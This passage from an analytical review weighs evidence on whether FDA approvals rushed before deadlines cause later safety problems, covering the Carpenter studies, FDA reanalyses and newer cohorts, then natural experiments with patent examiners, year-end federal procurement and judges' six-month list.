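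Many drugs are both near-deadline approvals and reviewed in under 200 days, including priority drugs approved on their first goal date, since a six-month clock runs out after about 183 days. In a model of this kind the two ratios multiply, and 1.90 × 0.46 is about 0.87. Such a drug would have slightly fewer expected events than a drug with a longer review and no deadline close by. A standard drug approved in month 10 would get the full ratio of 1.90. On these figures, the excess is mainly in standard reviews, whereas Carpenter and colleagues found a similar effect in both standard and priority reviews. The multiplication assumes that proximity to the deadline matters equally for short and long reviews, so it doesn't show which finding is right.

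### Later cohorts and the length of the review

Two more recent cohorts have results on review length, which differs from deadline proximity but helps in interpreting it. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, looked at 83 antibody drugs on the market in March 2020. They found no link between later boxed warnings and either the time from submission to approval or priority review.

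This null result is weak evidence. Only 13 of the antibodies had received a boxed warning after approval, and the more recently approved ones had had little time to receive one. The study also left out three antibodies that had already left the market for safety reasons, which are the drugs most relevant to a study of bad approvals.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, followed 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. Among the 260 most recent, drugs with reviews longer than 400 days had their first FDA safety action, such as a new boxed warning, in about a sixth of the time that other drugs took (time ratio 0.16, interval 0.03 to 0.73).

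A review of more than 400 days goes past the first goal date for almost any drug, even under the longer review clock used since 2012. The result therefore suggests that late approvals have more safety problems, or at least earlier ones. This fits the idea that difficult applications take longer and stay risky, but it fits less well with the prediction that the FDA returns to its usual standard once the deadline has passed. It does not refute that prediction, because some of these long reviews must have ended just before the goal date of a second cycle, and because these drugs were compared with all others, not just those approved near a deadline.

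The 2026 study also gives reason to be careful with any single cohort. Downing and colleagues had found about twice as many safety events among biologics as among conventional drugs. In the 2026 study, conventional small-molecule drugs had earlier safety actions than biologics. The two studies cover different years and measure slightly different things, but a predictor that reverses from one decade to the next is unlikely to reflect a stable property of drugs. The link between near-deadline approval and safety problems has held up better so far, although the best evidence for it comes from drugs approved before 2011.

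### Differences between the drugs themselves

A hypothetical example shows how much of the reported effect could arise without any rushing if difficult drugs are more often approved near the deadline. Suppose the FDA approves 300 drugs, 100 of them near the deadline. Of the 300, 100 are difficult and have an 8% chance of a later safety problem, while the other 200 have a 2% chance. If half of the near-deadline drugs are difficult, compared with a quarter of the others, the expected rates of safety problems are 5% and 3.5%, an odds ratio of about 1.5. If 80 of the near-deadline drugs and 20 of the others are difficult, the odds ratio rises to 2.7.

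An odds ratio of 5 or 6 would therefore require extreme sorting or much larger differences in risk. Moderate sorting could explain a true ratio near the lower end of the published intervals, which is between 1.2 and 1.5 for both withdrawals and boxed warnings in the two Carpenter studies. It could also explain much of the 1.90 that Downing and colleagues found.

Researchers can adjust for the kinds of difficulty they can measure. Carpenter and colleagues included priority status, because priority drugs offer something new and may be harder to judge, and the number of existing drugs for the disease, because the FDA knows less about the first treatments for a condition. Priority status made no significant difference to withdrawals or boxed warnings. Drugs for diseases that already had many treatments were more likely to receive new boxed warnings, the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliarity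 caused the safety problems.

Their main regressions leave out a more worrying difference, which is whether a drug already had a boxed warning at approval. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of small-molecule drugs submitted from late 1997 and on the market by the end of 2009. According to the regulatory news service RAPS, they found that drugs with a boxed warning at approval were nearly four times as likely to receive another one later. A drug with a known serious danger probably also needs longer discussions about its label at the end of the review. If such drugs tend to be approved close to the goal date, they would raise the rate of later boxed warnings among drugs approved near that date even if nobody had rushed.

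Schick and colleagues also found that priority drugs had more serious safety problems after approval. They point out that doctors accept more risk in a drug for a serious condition. A later warning on such a drug does not necessarily mean the FDA made a mistake, since the agency might have known about the danger when it approved the drug. Withdrawals are better evidence of a mistake, but they are the outcome with the fewest cases.

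Apart from these two characteristics, Schick and colleagues found that easily quantified information from the review generally did not predict later problems. Clark Nardinelli, a coauthor, was also among the FDA economists who disputed the 2008 study. They conclude that the problems may not be avoidable with the data that reviewers now have. If this is right, an extra month before approval would have prevented few of them, and deadline pressure is a less likely cause. The conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. A reviewer with more time can read individual case reports, ask the firm for another analysis or insist on a stronger warning, and these steps could help even if a few simple variables don't predict which drugs will cause harm.

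Cohort studies by Carpenter's teams and by Downing and colleagues both found more recorded problems among drugs approved near a deadline. Researchers cannot observe the same drug with and without a deadline close by, so to attribute the excess to the deadline, they have to assume that they have adjusted for every important difference between the drugs. But review teams choose when to approve a drug partly on the basis of doubts that are never recorded in a dataset.

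## Reanalyses by FDA economists and the authors' replies

The FDA disputed Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's study as soon as it appeared in March 2008. The agency said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. KFF Health News reported that the FDA's own database of approval times differed from Carpenter's and that a detailed letter would follow. The authors rechecked their statistics and told the agency they stood by the findings, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

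FDA officials also objected to the idea that deadline pressure makes approvals less safe. Janet Woodcock said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse if it had doubts about safety. Her statement is not evidence of how review teams behave when the goal date is close.

Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date, yet the study counted only 97 of 313 as near-deadline approvals. Both statements can be true if Throckmorton included the goal dates of later review cycles and the study did not.

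### The 2008 letter and the correction

In July 2008 the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the study, printed a letter from Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA, along with Carpenter's reply. The FDA also released its own data on 314 new molecular entities that it received between 1993 and 2004 and approved by the end of 2005. The agency counted withdrawals and new boxed warnings up to December 2007.

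The FDA counted an approval as near-deadline only if it came in the first review cycle and in the last two months of a 6-, 10- or 12-month clock. This gave 88 near-deadline approvals instead of 97. Both sides counted 11 withdrawals, but the FDA placed five of them in the near-deadline group, while the study placed seven there.

Moving two withdrawn drugs out of the near-deadline group, and changing nothing else, cuts the unadjusted odds ratio for withdrawal from 4.1 to about 2.0. With all of the FDA's regrouping, the odds ratio is 2.2 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.4). The FDA's p-value of 0.19 means that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five if timing had no effect. The result is no longer statistically significant, but the interval includes the original estimate of 4.1, so the FDA's data neither confirm an effect on withdrawals nor rule one out.

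CTV News listed the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol as approvals that came just before the deadline and later caused problems. These best-known cases are also near-deadline approvals in the FDA's data, as is the antibiotic Raxar. The FDA approved each of the five on the last day of its clock or within three days of it.

Carpenter accepted some of the criticism. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* quotes a 151-page memo in which he admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings". He added that the FDA had missed many boxed warnings itself, and he released his raw data. In his revised figures, the rate of serious safety problems (withdrawals or new boxed warnings) was 15% among 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% among 226 others.

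The table compares the three sets of figures. It counts each drug that had both a boxed warning and a withdrawal only once. The odds ratios are unadjusted, and the correction's counts are calculated from its rounded percentages.

| Source of the count | Near-deadline drugs with a problem | Other drugs with a problem | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study as first published | 14 of 97 (14%) | 7 of 216 (3%) | 5.0 (2.0 to 12.9) |
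| Authors' correction | about 13 of 88 (15%) | about 11 of 226 (5%) | 3.4 (1.5 to 7.9) |
| FDA data | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) | 1.5 (0.7 to 3.2) |

After the correction, the two sides agreed on the size of both groups and on the rate of problems among near-deadline drugs. They disagreed about the other drugs, of which the FDA counted roughly a dozen more as having a serious problem. Whether the 2008 finding holds depends almost entirely on this difference.

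Carpenter's complaint that the FDA missed boxed warnings does not explain this gap, because the FDA's list contains more drugs with problems than his. The FDA may have found warnings that his team overlooked, or the two sides may have used different rules about which warnings to count.

### The drugs in the comparison group

The FDA's list names each drug with a problem, so anyone can check how the result depends on individual cases. It has 10 new boxed warnings among the near-deadline drugs and 19 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of 1.4 (interval 0.6 to 3.1).

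Eight of the 19 warnings are on psychiatric drugs, including Zyprexa, Seroquel and Celexa, and all eight date from 2005 or 2006. Most were part of class-wide FDA warnings about suicidal thoughts in young people taking antidepressants and deaths among elderly dementia patients taking antipsychotics. Such a warning is poor evidence that the FDA made a mistake in reviewing a particular drug.

The near-deadline group also has class-wide warnings. Avandia and Actos, two diabetes drugs of the same type, received their warnings on the same day in August 2007. Without these two and the eight psychiatric warnings, the counts are 8 of 88 and 11 of 226, which raises the odds ratio to 2.0 (interval 0.8 to 5.0). This adjustment is rough because a few of the remaining warnings also covered several similar drugs.

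Smaller decisions matter too:

- The antibiotic Trovan appears twice in the near-deadline group because its two forms had different active ingredients. Counting it once lowers the FDA's odds ratio for boxed warnings from 1.4 to 1.3.
- The FDA approved the eczema cream Elidel two days before the end of 12 months. It arrived in fiscal 2001, when both a 10-month and a 12-month goal applied, but the FDA used only the 10-month goal and put Elidel in the comparison group. Moving it to the near-deadline group raises the ratio to 1.6.
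- The HIV drug Epivir counts as near-deadline although the FDA approved it seven weeks before the six-month mark. It also arrived in fiscal 1995, when priority drugs had no separate goal. Moving it to the comparison group lowers the ratio to 1.2.

The FDA acknowledges in a footnote that the months it used may not be the actual goals for individual applications. This weakness is surprising, because the agency set the goal date for every application and could have used the real dates.

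Of the 23 comparison drugs on the list that later had problems, the FDA approved only two before the near-deadline months: Orlaam, a treatment for opioid addiction approved in 18 days, and the HIV drug Invirase. It approved the other 21 after those months, 19 of them in a second or third review cycle.

The FDA did not publish how many of the 226 approvals were late. If fewer than about 142 were, late approvals had a higher rate of problems than near-deadline ones. Early approvals would then look much safer than both. That pattern would fit sorting better than rushing.

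However, the 19 drugs approved in later cycles had additional goal dates, and if Throckmorton was right, the FDA probably approved many of them just before one of those dates. Deadline pressure could therefore also have caused some of the problems in the comparison group. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues had reported in 2007 that near-deadline drugs had a different safety record from later approvals, but they did so before the FDA's corrections.

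### "Time Enough for Safety"

Carpenter returned to the question with different coauthors in 2012. They cite the FDA's letter as part of a debate about the earlier study and say their own purpose is substantially different. Their odds ratio for withdrawal was 6.92, compared with 2.2 from the FDA's 2008 counts.

Several differences could explain the gap. Carpenter and colleagues also counted withdrawals in other countries, and their sample included later approvals. Their model had a separate term for each disease, which tends to produce odds ratios further from 1 than the raw counts do. The confidence interval, from about 1.5 to 32, also includes 2.2. Carpenter and colleagues left out five drugs with missing data but report that including them gave essentially the same results.

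FDA staff Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded to the 2012 analysis in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables, differences between drugs that could affect both the timing of approval and later safety. They also say the data contain several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they find that the link between time constraints and safety problems is "neither robust nor statistically significant".

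The comment is listed in the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive for research data, but seems not to have appeared in a journal, and Carpenter's team seems not to have published a reply. The comment therefore deserves less weight than the 2008 exchange, in which both sides published responses and released data.

The criticism about confounding variables is partly fair. The 2012 paper adjusted for several obvious ones, but its main regressions left out boxed warnings at approval and the number of patients who took each drug.

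In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found that drugs with more prescriptions soon after launch were more likely to receive a boxed warning. If firms press hardest for a prompt decision on the drugs they expect to sell best, drugs approved near the deadline could receive more warnings even if the FDA reviewed them as well as other drugs.

Adjusting for sales can bias the analysis, because sales depend partly on the FDA's decision. A rushed review might produce a label with too few warnings, and doctors might then prescribe the drug more widely. Adjusting for prescriptions would remove some of the harm the analysis was supposed to measure. A sales forecast made before approval would be a better variable.

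The nonsignificant result is also hard to interpret. The odds ratio may have fallen close to 1, which would count against a deadline effect, or it may have stayed near 2 or 3 with a wider confidence interval. The second outcome is likely whenever researchers add variables to a regression with so few events. By a common rule of thumb, a regression needs about ten events for each variable, and the FDA's 2008 list has only 11 withdrawals. The small number of withdrawals is as much a problem for the 2012 regression as for any reanalysis with more variables.

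If researchers misdate drugs at random, they put some near-deadline approvals in the comparison group and some comparison approvals in the near-deadline group, which usually makes a real difference look smaller. But errors more common among drugs with safety problems can create a difference where none exists. The corrections that Carpenter accepted in 2008 lowered the unadjusted ratio from 5.0 to 3.4, so the original errors had on balance exaggerated the finding.

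### The 2017 study of premarket predictors

The economists who wrote the comment took part in a second, peer-reviewed study with two FDA colleagues. In it, Schick and colleagues examined 219 drugs to see whether anything known before approval predicted a later boxed warning or withdrawal. By July 2016, 30 of the drugs had received a new boxed warning and 11 had left the market for safety reasons.

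Neither clinical trial size nor review timing predicted these outcomes. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, describes the timing variable as how close to the goal date the FDA approved a drug. The study therefore tested deadline proximity directly, and its result conflicts with the 2012 findings.

A null result from 219 drugs is evidence against a large effect but not against a moderate one. If a quarter of the drugs were near-deadline approvals, a simple comparison would detect a true odds ratio of 3.27, the 2012 estimate for boxed warnings, about five times in six. It would detect a ratio of 2 only about four times in ten for boxed warnings and about one time in five for withdrawals. The study could therefore easily have missed an effect as small as the 1.90 that Downing and colleagues found for a broader set of safety events.

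The study also leaves out many of the drugs behind the original finding. It covers drugs submitted from 21 November 1997, but 8 of the 13 near-deadline drugs with problems on the FDA's 2008 list were submitted earlier. They include Rezulin, Baycol and the cancer drug Xeloda, which was submitted three weeks before the study period began. Deadline pressure may have done more harm in the first years of the user-fee law, before the FDA had adapted to its goals. It is equally possible that the early excess was due to chance and disappeared when researchers looked at newer drugs.

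The 2017 study provides stronger evidence on confounding, since it found that priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely as other drugs to receive a later boxed warning. In the FDA's 2008 data, 7 of the 10 boxed warnings in the near-deadline group were on priority drugs, compared with 2 of the 19 in the other group, so priority status could explain part of the difference between the groups.

Differences in priority status alone could produce an unadjusted odds ratio as large as the 1.4 in the FDA's data. In an example with invented shares, 60% of near-deadline drugs and 25% of the others have priority status, and 5% of standard drugs later receive a boxed warning. If the odds for priority drugs are 3.51 times as high, about 16% of them receive one. The expected rates are then 11% for near-deadline drugs and 8% for the others, an odds ratio of about 1.5 without any deadline effect. The objection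 is weaker against the 2012 study, which adjusted for priority status and still found a ratio of 3.27.

Schick and colleagues also examined drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval. When these drugs received another, it was usually because of new safety information unrelated to the original warning. This is some evidence against the idea that hurried teams knowingly accept labels that are too weak, because if they did, we would expect later warnings to strengthen the existing ones. But the finding covers only drugs whose main danger was already in a boxed warning, and a rushed team might also miss a separate danger.

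### Interests and access to records

The FDA was defending its own decisions and a programme that paid for much of its reviewing. Before the dispute, Nardinelli had also coauthored a paper with Begosh and colleagues that found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings after the user-fee law. Carpenter's team had a published finding to defend. These interests are a reason to check both sides' work, but not to dismiss either side.

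The FDA has better evidence on dates because it knows when each application arrived and how many review cycles it went through. Carpenter's revised figures use groups of the same size as the FDA's, which suggests that he largely accepted its dates. The agency has no such advantage on boxed warnings, since labels are public and the disagreement may be about which warnings to count.

The corrected dates weaken the withdrawal result most. That result was the most alarming part of the 2008 study, and it is not statistically significant in the FDA's data. The link with boxed warnings is uncertain but not refuted, because it depends on the disputed drugs in the comparison group. Woodcock's point that the FDA can refuse approval does not affect either result. Confounding is the most serious remaining objection, and it applies even if every date and warning is correct.

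An odds ratio of 5 is no longer a reasonable summary of the 2008 data. A ratio between 1 and 2 fits the FDA's counts better, and one of about 3 is still possible if Carpenter's revised list of warnings is right. Downing and colleagues' result makes it harder to attribute the whole link between deadlines and safety problems to errors in Carpenter's data, but confounding remains a problem.

### Requirements for a decisive reanalysis

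A better study would use the actual goal date of every review cycle, including extensions, and compare early, near-deadline and late approvals. It would also include complete responses, because a team that approves fewer doubtful drugs near the deadline may be sending more of them back. The researchers would decide in advance how to treat class-wide warnings. The people classifying the warnings would not know when the FDA approved each drug, so their view of deadlines could not influence which warnings they count.

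The study would also need many more drugs. Suppose a quarter of approvals are near-deadline and 9% of the others later receive a boxed warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, researchers would need about 740 drugs. For withdrawals, at the 2.7% rate in the FDA's comparison group, they would need more than 2,000, about twice the number of new molecular entities in Carpenter and colleagues' sample from 1950 to 2008.

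It may therefore be possible to do a decisive study of boxed warnings, but not of withdrawals alone. Doernberg and colleagues have already followed 560 drugs, approved between 2001 and 2019, through the end of 2024. Adding the approvals from 1993 to 2000 would probably bring the total above 740, and the FDA has the goal dates for all of these drugs.

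## Natural experiments with year-end rushes and allotted review time

Natural experiments avoid some of the confounding in the drug cohorts because the pressure they examine is unrelated to the case under review. The calendar sets the date of Thanksgiving, regardless of whether the drug under review is safe. A patent examiner's promotion reduces the time allotted for every application, regardless of its quality.

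Although the date of a holiday is fixed, the review team decides which drugs to approve before it, so a study that groups drugs by approval date compares groups that the reviewers formed. The design is stronger if the pressure on each case depends on something settled before work on it began, such as the day a lawyer filed a motion.

### Surges at year-ends, month-ends and holidays

In a 2021 study in an economics journal, Cohen and colleagues looked for rushes of approvals before dates with no legal force. Their US data cover 3,312 applications that the FDA approved between January 1980 and September 2016, 636 of them with priority review. They also used 4,871 approvals up to June 2014 by the European Union's central drug agency and by regulators in the UK, several other European countries, Japan, China and South Korea.

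December had 15.07% of the year's approvals in the United States and 21.06% in the other countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. That is nearly twice as many as in an average other month in the United States, and almost three times as many elsewhere.

Approvals also rose at the end of each month. US regulators issued 45.5% more approvals from day 21 onwards than in either of the earlier ten-day periods, and regulators elsewhere issued 50.5% more. The last period is about 4% longer on average, which explains very little of the difference.

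The holiday results are the best evidence that these surges come from people finishing pending work. The FDA approved about 0.8 more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving than in other weeks outside December, which averaged roughly 1.6 approvals. Regulators in other countries approved slightly fewer than usual that week. In the week before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in the three Asian countries and fell in the United States and Europe. The Asian rise was significant only at the 10% level, perhaps because the group includes Japan, which moved its new year to 1 January in 1873.

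Cohen and colleagues argue that formal rules cannot explain the pattern. Review targets differ between countries, at about 300 days for a standard drug in the United States and 210 in the EU, so they would not produce a December surge everywhere. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, so a push to raise the annual count should produce a surge in September, when that year ends. This second argument does not work for the EU, China or South Korea, where the fiscal year ends in December. The approval dates outside the United States are also less reliable, because the commercial database sometimes gives a drug's launch date instead.

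Part of the month-end surge could instead be ordinary bunching before the FDA's goal dates. These dates fall a whole number of months after submission, so if firms tend to submit at the end of a month, the goal dates will fall there too. The study tested whether firms aimed for particular months but not whether they submitted on particular days.

### Adverse-event reports

Cohen and colleagues measured safety by counting adverse-event reports in FDA data from 2004 to 2016 and in the EU's equivalent database. They compared drugs approved in the same year for the same disease. The table converts their coefficients and standard errors into percentages with 95% confidence intervals.

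| Approved in | Reports in the US | Reports in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more (0% to 51% more) | 18% more (6% to 32% more) |
| Last ten days of a month | 24% more (8% to 42% more) | 8% more (0% to 17% more) |
| Week before US Thanksgiving | 144% more (38% to 331% more) | 27% fewer (48% fewer to 2% more) |

The December excess is similar in the US and Europe, although the US figure is significant only at the 10% level. The Thanksgiving excess appears only in the US, as one would expect if the holiday caused a rush. But an excess of 144% is too large to be a believable effect of a hurried week. Fewer than 100 drugs in the US sample won approval just before Thanksgiving, so a few drugs with many reports could account for it.

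Lunar New Year shows how easily this can happen. The holiday should put no pressure on American reviewers, and US drugs approved in the week before it did not have significantly more reports in total. But in an appendix that adjusts for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, those drugs had about 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant difference. In the same analysis, drugs approved in December, the month at the centre of the study, had only 24% more.

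The published standard errors may also be too small. A drug with several uses enters the regressions once for each disease, and the standard errors account for correlation between drugs for the same disease but not between repeated entries for the same drug. The December and month-end results have the same problem, but they deserve more weight than the holiday results because they are based on far more drugs.

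Another test is whether the excess grows with the size of the rush. December drugs had more reports in years when December had a larger share of all approvals. In the United States, an increase of nine percentage points in that share was associated with about 10% more reports per December drug, and the EU result was similar. Cohen and colleagues treat the share as a sign of workload, but they could not observe when regulators refused drugs. A high share may also mean that few approvals came earlier in the year and that officials wanted to improve the count.

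### Why adverse-event counts are a weak measure

The number of adverse-event reports depends partly on how widely a drug is used, so Cohen and colleagues adjusted for US prescriptions using a national survey of medical spending. The December excess rose to 41% after this adjustment, so wider use does not seem to explain the US result. The adjustment is rough, though, because it sorts drugs into ten groups by number of prescriptions, and a household survey probably provides little data on drugs that patients receive mainly in hospital.

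The counts also omit older drugs' early years on the market. The US data begin in 2004, so a drug approved in 1985 has no reports from its first 19 years, when doctors were most likely to discover an unknown danger. Comparing drugs approved in the same year is fairer but does not recover the missing reports.

The size of the excess depends on the statistical method. The main regressions use the logarithm of the number of reports, which limits the influence of drugs with very many reports. A Poisson regression, which gives those drugs more influence, estimates the December excess at 107% in the US and a statistically insignificant 16% in the EU. All of these estimates are positive, but the gap between 23% and 107% suggests that a small number of drugs with very many reports strongly affect the result.

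### Different drugs or timed submissions

Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. The US excess remained after they adjusted for disease, priority status and prescriptions, and they found no spike in review times for drugs approved in December.

They also compared how novel the drugs were, since novel drugs may be harder to assess. They called a drug chemically novel if its molecule was less than 33% similar to existing drugs, and also recorded whether it was the first in its class. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than other drugs on either measure. US drugs approved at month-ends were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to be chemically novel, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

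These tests make the simplest form of sorting less likely, but a drug can be hard to judge without being novel. This analysis would count a conventional molecule with unusual liver test results as ordinary, but reviewers would know about those results and might have delayed the decision until December because of them.

Firms could also cause the pattern by timing weak applications to come up for decision at a busy moment. A firm aiming for a December decision would submit a standard application in February or a priority application in June. Cohen and colleagues collected the submission dates of 1,890 US drugs from approval letters and calculated when each FDA decision was due. They found no surge of drugs due in December. Those drugs had about 12% fewer adverse-event reports than others, with an interval from 41% fewer to 31% more.

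This counts against deliberate timing by firms, but it also casts some doubt on the main finding. A drug's due date depends mostly on when the firm submitted it, so comparing drugs by due date reduces the influence of reviewers' choices about which drugs to approve in December. Drugs due in December were presumably more likely to be approved then, so if December reviews are worse, these drugs should show at least part of the excess. They show none. The interval includes an excess of 23%, however, so this cleaner comparison does not refute the December effect, though it does not support it either.

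### The estimate of deaths

Cohen and colleagues also estimated how many deaths the December rush might cause. Regulators in the United States and the EU approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 adverse-event reports each. If each of the 77 drugs had 20% more reports than that, the excess would be about 18,500 reports a year. In the US data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 extra deaths a year. At $885,000 per life, the annual loss is about $1.2 billion. Other scenarios in their appendix raise the figures to 9,000 deaths and $8 billion.

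The lower estimate rests on four assumptions that Cohen and colleagues regard as conservative:

- Regulators would have approved every December drug anyway, but with more careful labels and doses, so that it would have had the average number of reports.
- A report counts against a drug only if the drug is the primary suspect.
- Hospital stays, disabilities and other harms short of death cost nothing.
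- A life is worth $885,000, a low figure that comes from past federal payouts.

The calculation also relies on the much less conservative assumption that better review would have prevented every additional reported death. This can overcount preventable deaths, because many people who take drugs for serious diseases die of the disease, and a report records only a suspicion about the cause. Underreporting has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

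The estimate also omits the uncertainty in the 20% figure. Across the US confidence interval, the same arithmetic gives between zero and about 3,600 deaths. The 1,200 reports per drug are apparently a total over all the years in the database, so "a year" refers to the drugs approved in a single December, and the deaths linked to them may occur over a decade or more. The figure of 1,400 is best read as an illustration of what a 20% excess would mean if it were real and the reports reflected harm that the drugs caused.

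Cohen and colleagues say the effect on public welfare is unclear because they could observe reports of harm but not the benefits to patients who got a useful drug sooner. They therefore present the loss as the minimum benefit that rushed reviews would need to produce to be worthwhile.

### Smoothing and re-review

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to spread approvals out, for example by barring a regulator from approving more than twice as many drugs in a month as it averaged over the previous 11 months. By the study's figures, this cap would do little in the United States, where December approvals are 1.95 times the average for other months. In the other countries combined, it would cut December approvals by about a third. A stricter cap would delay some drugs whose reviews were complete, and it could make the FDA miss goal dates.

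Their second suggestion is a "holding-tank" for drugs approved at the end of a year or month, or before a long holiday. These drugs would go through one more evaluation after the date had passed, in early January for example, before they could go on sale. This would weaken the motive to rush, because approving a drug in December would no longer finish the reviewer's work on it.

The full version of the holding tank would probably be more expensive and complicated than the paper suggests when it calls both ideas relatively cheap and simple. The FDA would have to review about 42% of its new drugs a second time, because that share of US approvals comes in the last ten days of the month. A version limited to December would cover 15%. It would also be hard to ensure that the second review is more than a formality if the same team reconsiders its own decision a few weeks later.

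### Patent examiners with less time per application

Outside medicine, the most detailed evidence on review time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office allots each examiner a number of hours per application based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10% to 15%, presumably because senior examiners should work faster.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these cuts in review time as a natural experiment. They matched about 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and with a final outcome by July 2012, to some 9,000 examiners. They then compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, which removes lasting differences in leniency between examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random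 within a technical group, so a promoted examiner should not receive systematically better ones.

We should expect patent examiners to grant more patents when time is short, because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, and finding that reason takes work. Obviousness is the ground for refusal that takes the most work, since the examiner has to combine several earlier publications to show that a skilled person could easily have arrived at the invention.

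The table shows the hours for compound tools, one of the least complex fields, and the change in the grant rate across all fields relative to that of examiners at grade GS-7 of the federal pay scale. The last column adjusts for years of experience.

| Grade | Hours per application | Change in grant rate (percentage points) | Change after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | – | – |
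| GS-9 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the time allotted to patent examiners falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 as they are promoted. Halving an examiner's time is associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, which averages 68%. After promotion, examiners also searched less for earlier inventions themselves and issued fewer refusals for obviousness, as one would expect if they were short of time.

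Granting more patents would not be a problem if the additional patents were good. Frakes and Wasserman checked their quality using inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After a promotion cut an examiner's review time, the inventions she approved were less likely to be approved by those two offices. This is better evidence of quality than most drug studies have, because other specialists judged the same inventions. It covers only inventions whose owners applied in all three places, and those are probably not typical.

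The main objection is that promotion changes more than the hours. At the top two steps in the table, examiners also gain the right to sign off on some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's review, which could raise the grant rate by itself. But 6.6 of the 10.3 points come at lower grades, before examiners have any signing authority, so that authority cannot explain most of the rise.

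Examiners may also be unusually strict while they seek promotion, because the office checks their work for errors, and then relax once promoted. The additional grants would then reflect weaker incentives rather than less review time. The promotions at lower grades do not fully rule this out, because each also follows an assessment. The fall in obviousness refusals, which take the most time, fits the review-time explanation somewhat better.

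### Government purchases in the last week of the year

US federal agencies lose most of the money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the year as in an average other week. That last week accounted for about 9% of the year's procurement spending.

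Information technology projects that agencies bought at year-end also had substantially lower quality ratings. These ratings assess the projects themselves, so they measure bad decisions more directly than counts of adverse-event reports do.

It is unclear how much hurry contributes to the lower ratings. An agency that saves money for emergencies may have some left in the final week and spend it on the projects it had ranked lowest. Those projects would turn out worse even if officials wrote the contracts carefully. Liebman and Mahoney start from the premise that expiring budgets push agencies towards low-quality projects, so a worse choice of projects is part of the effect they set out to find. The equivalent for drugs would be a regulator approving weak applications to fill a quota, rather than missing a danger because it is rushed.

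Liebman and Mahoney also analysed the gains from letting agencies carry unused money into the next year, so that they would no longer lose money by waiting. Cohen and colleagues' cap on monthly approvals would instead leave the pressure in place and limit how officials could respond to it.

### Judges and the six-month list

US federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, but twice a year the courts publish the names of those with overdue work. This "six-month list" includes motions that have waited more than six months and cases older than three years. *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and found that judges close substantially more cases in the week before the courts compile the list. The paper calls its evidence that judges also make more errors only "suggestive".

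Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, has a better test of quality. Because the list comes out only twice a year, the filing date determines how long a judge has before a motion can appear on it. A motion filed just before 1 March or 30 August can appear after about seven months, while one filed a few days later can appear only after about thirteen. Comparing motions on either side of these dates is a regression discontinuity design, which assumes that cases just before and just after a cut-off differ only in how the rule treats them.

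Judges resolved the motions with the least allotted time about 14% faster than those with the most. On appeal, higher courts were also more likely to reverse the decisions made under more pressure. Later delays in the same cases offset some of the time saved. Petkun estimates that the list reduces processing time by about 4% across all motions.

The supplementary appendix, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), reports the size of the effect on quality for summary judgment motions (requests to decide a case without a trial) filed between 2005 and 2014. When judges had six more months before the list, the share of appealed decisions that higher courts upheld rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The share of motions that judges granted and the share that parties appealed hardly changed. Pressure seems to have made the decisions less accurate without favouring one side.

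The estimated effect on appeals is weaker among motions filed close to a cut-off, where the comparison should be most reliable. It is zero for motions filed within seven days and 3 points, but not statistically significant, for those filed within 14 days. These narrower comparisons use fewer cases, so they could easily miss an effect of 3 or 4 points. The motions filed before and after the cut-off also differ slightly, as the share of prisoners' rights cases is about 2 percentage points lower after it. However, moving the cut-offs by a month or two in either direction produces no significant effect on appeals, which suggests that the real dates matter.

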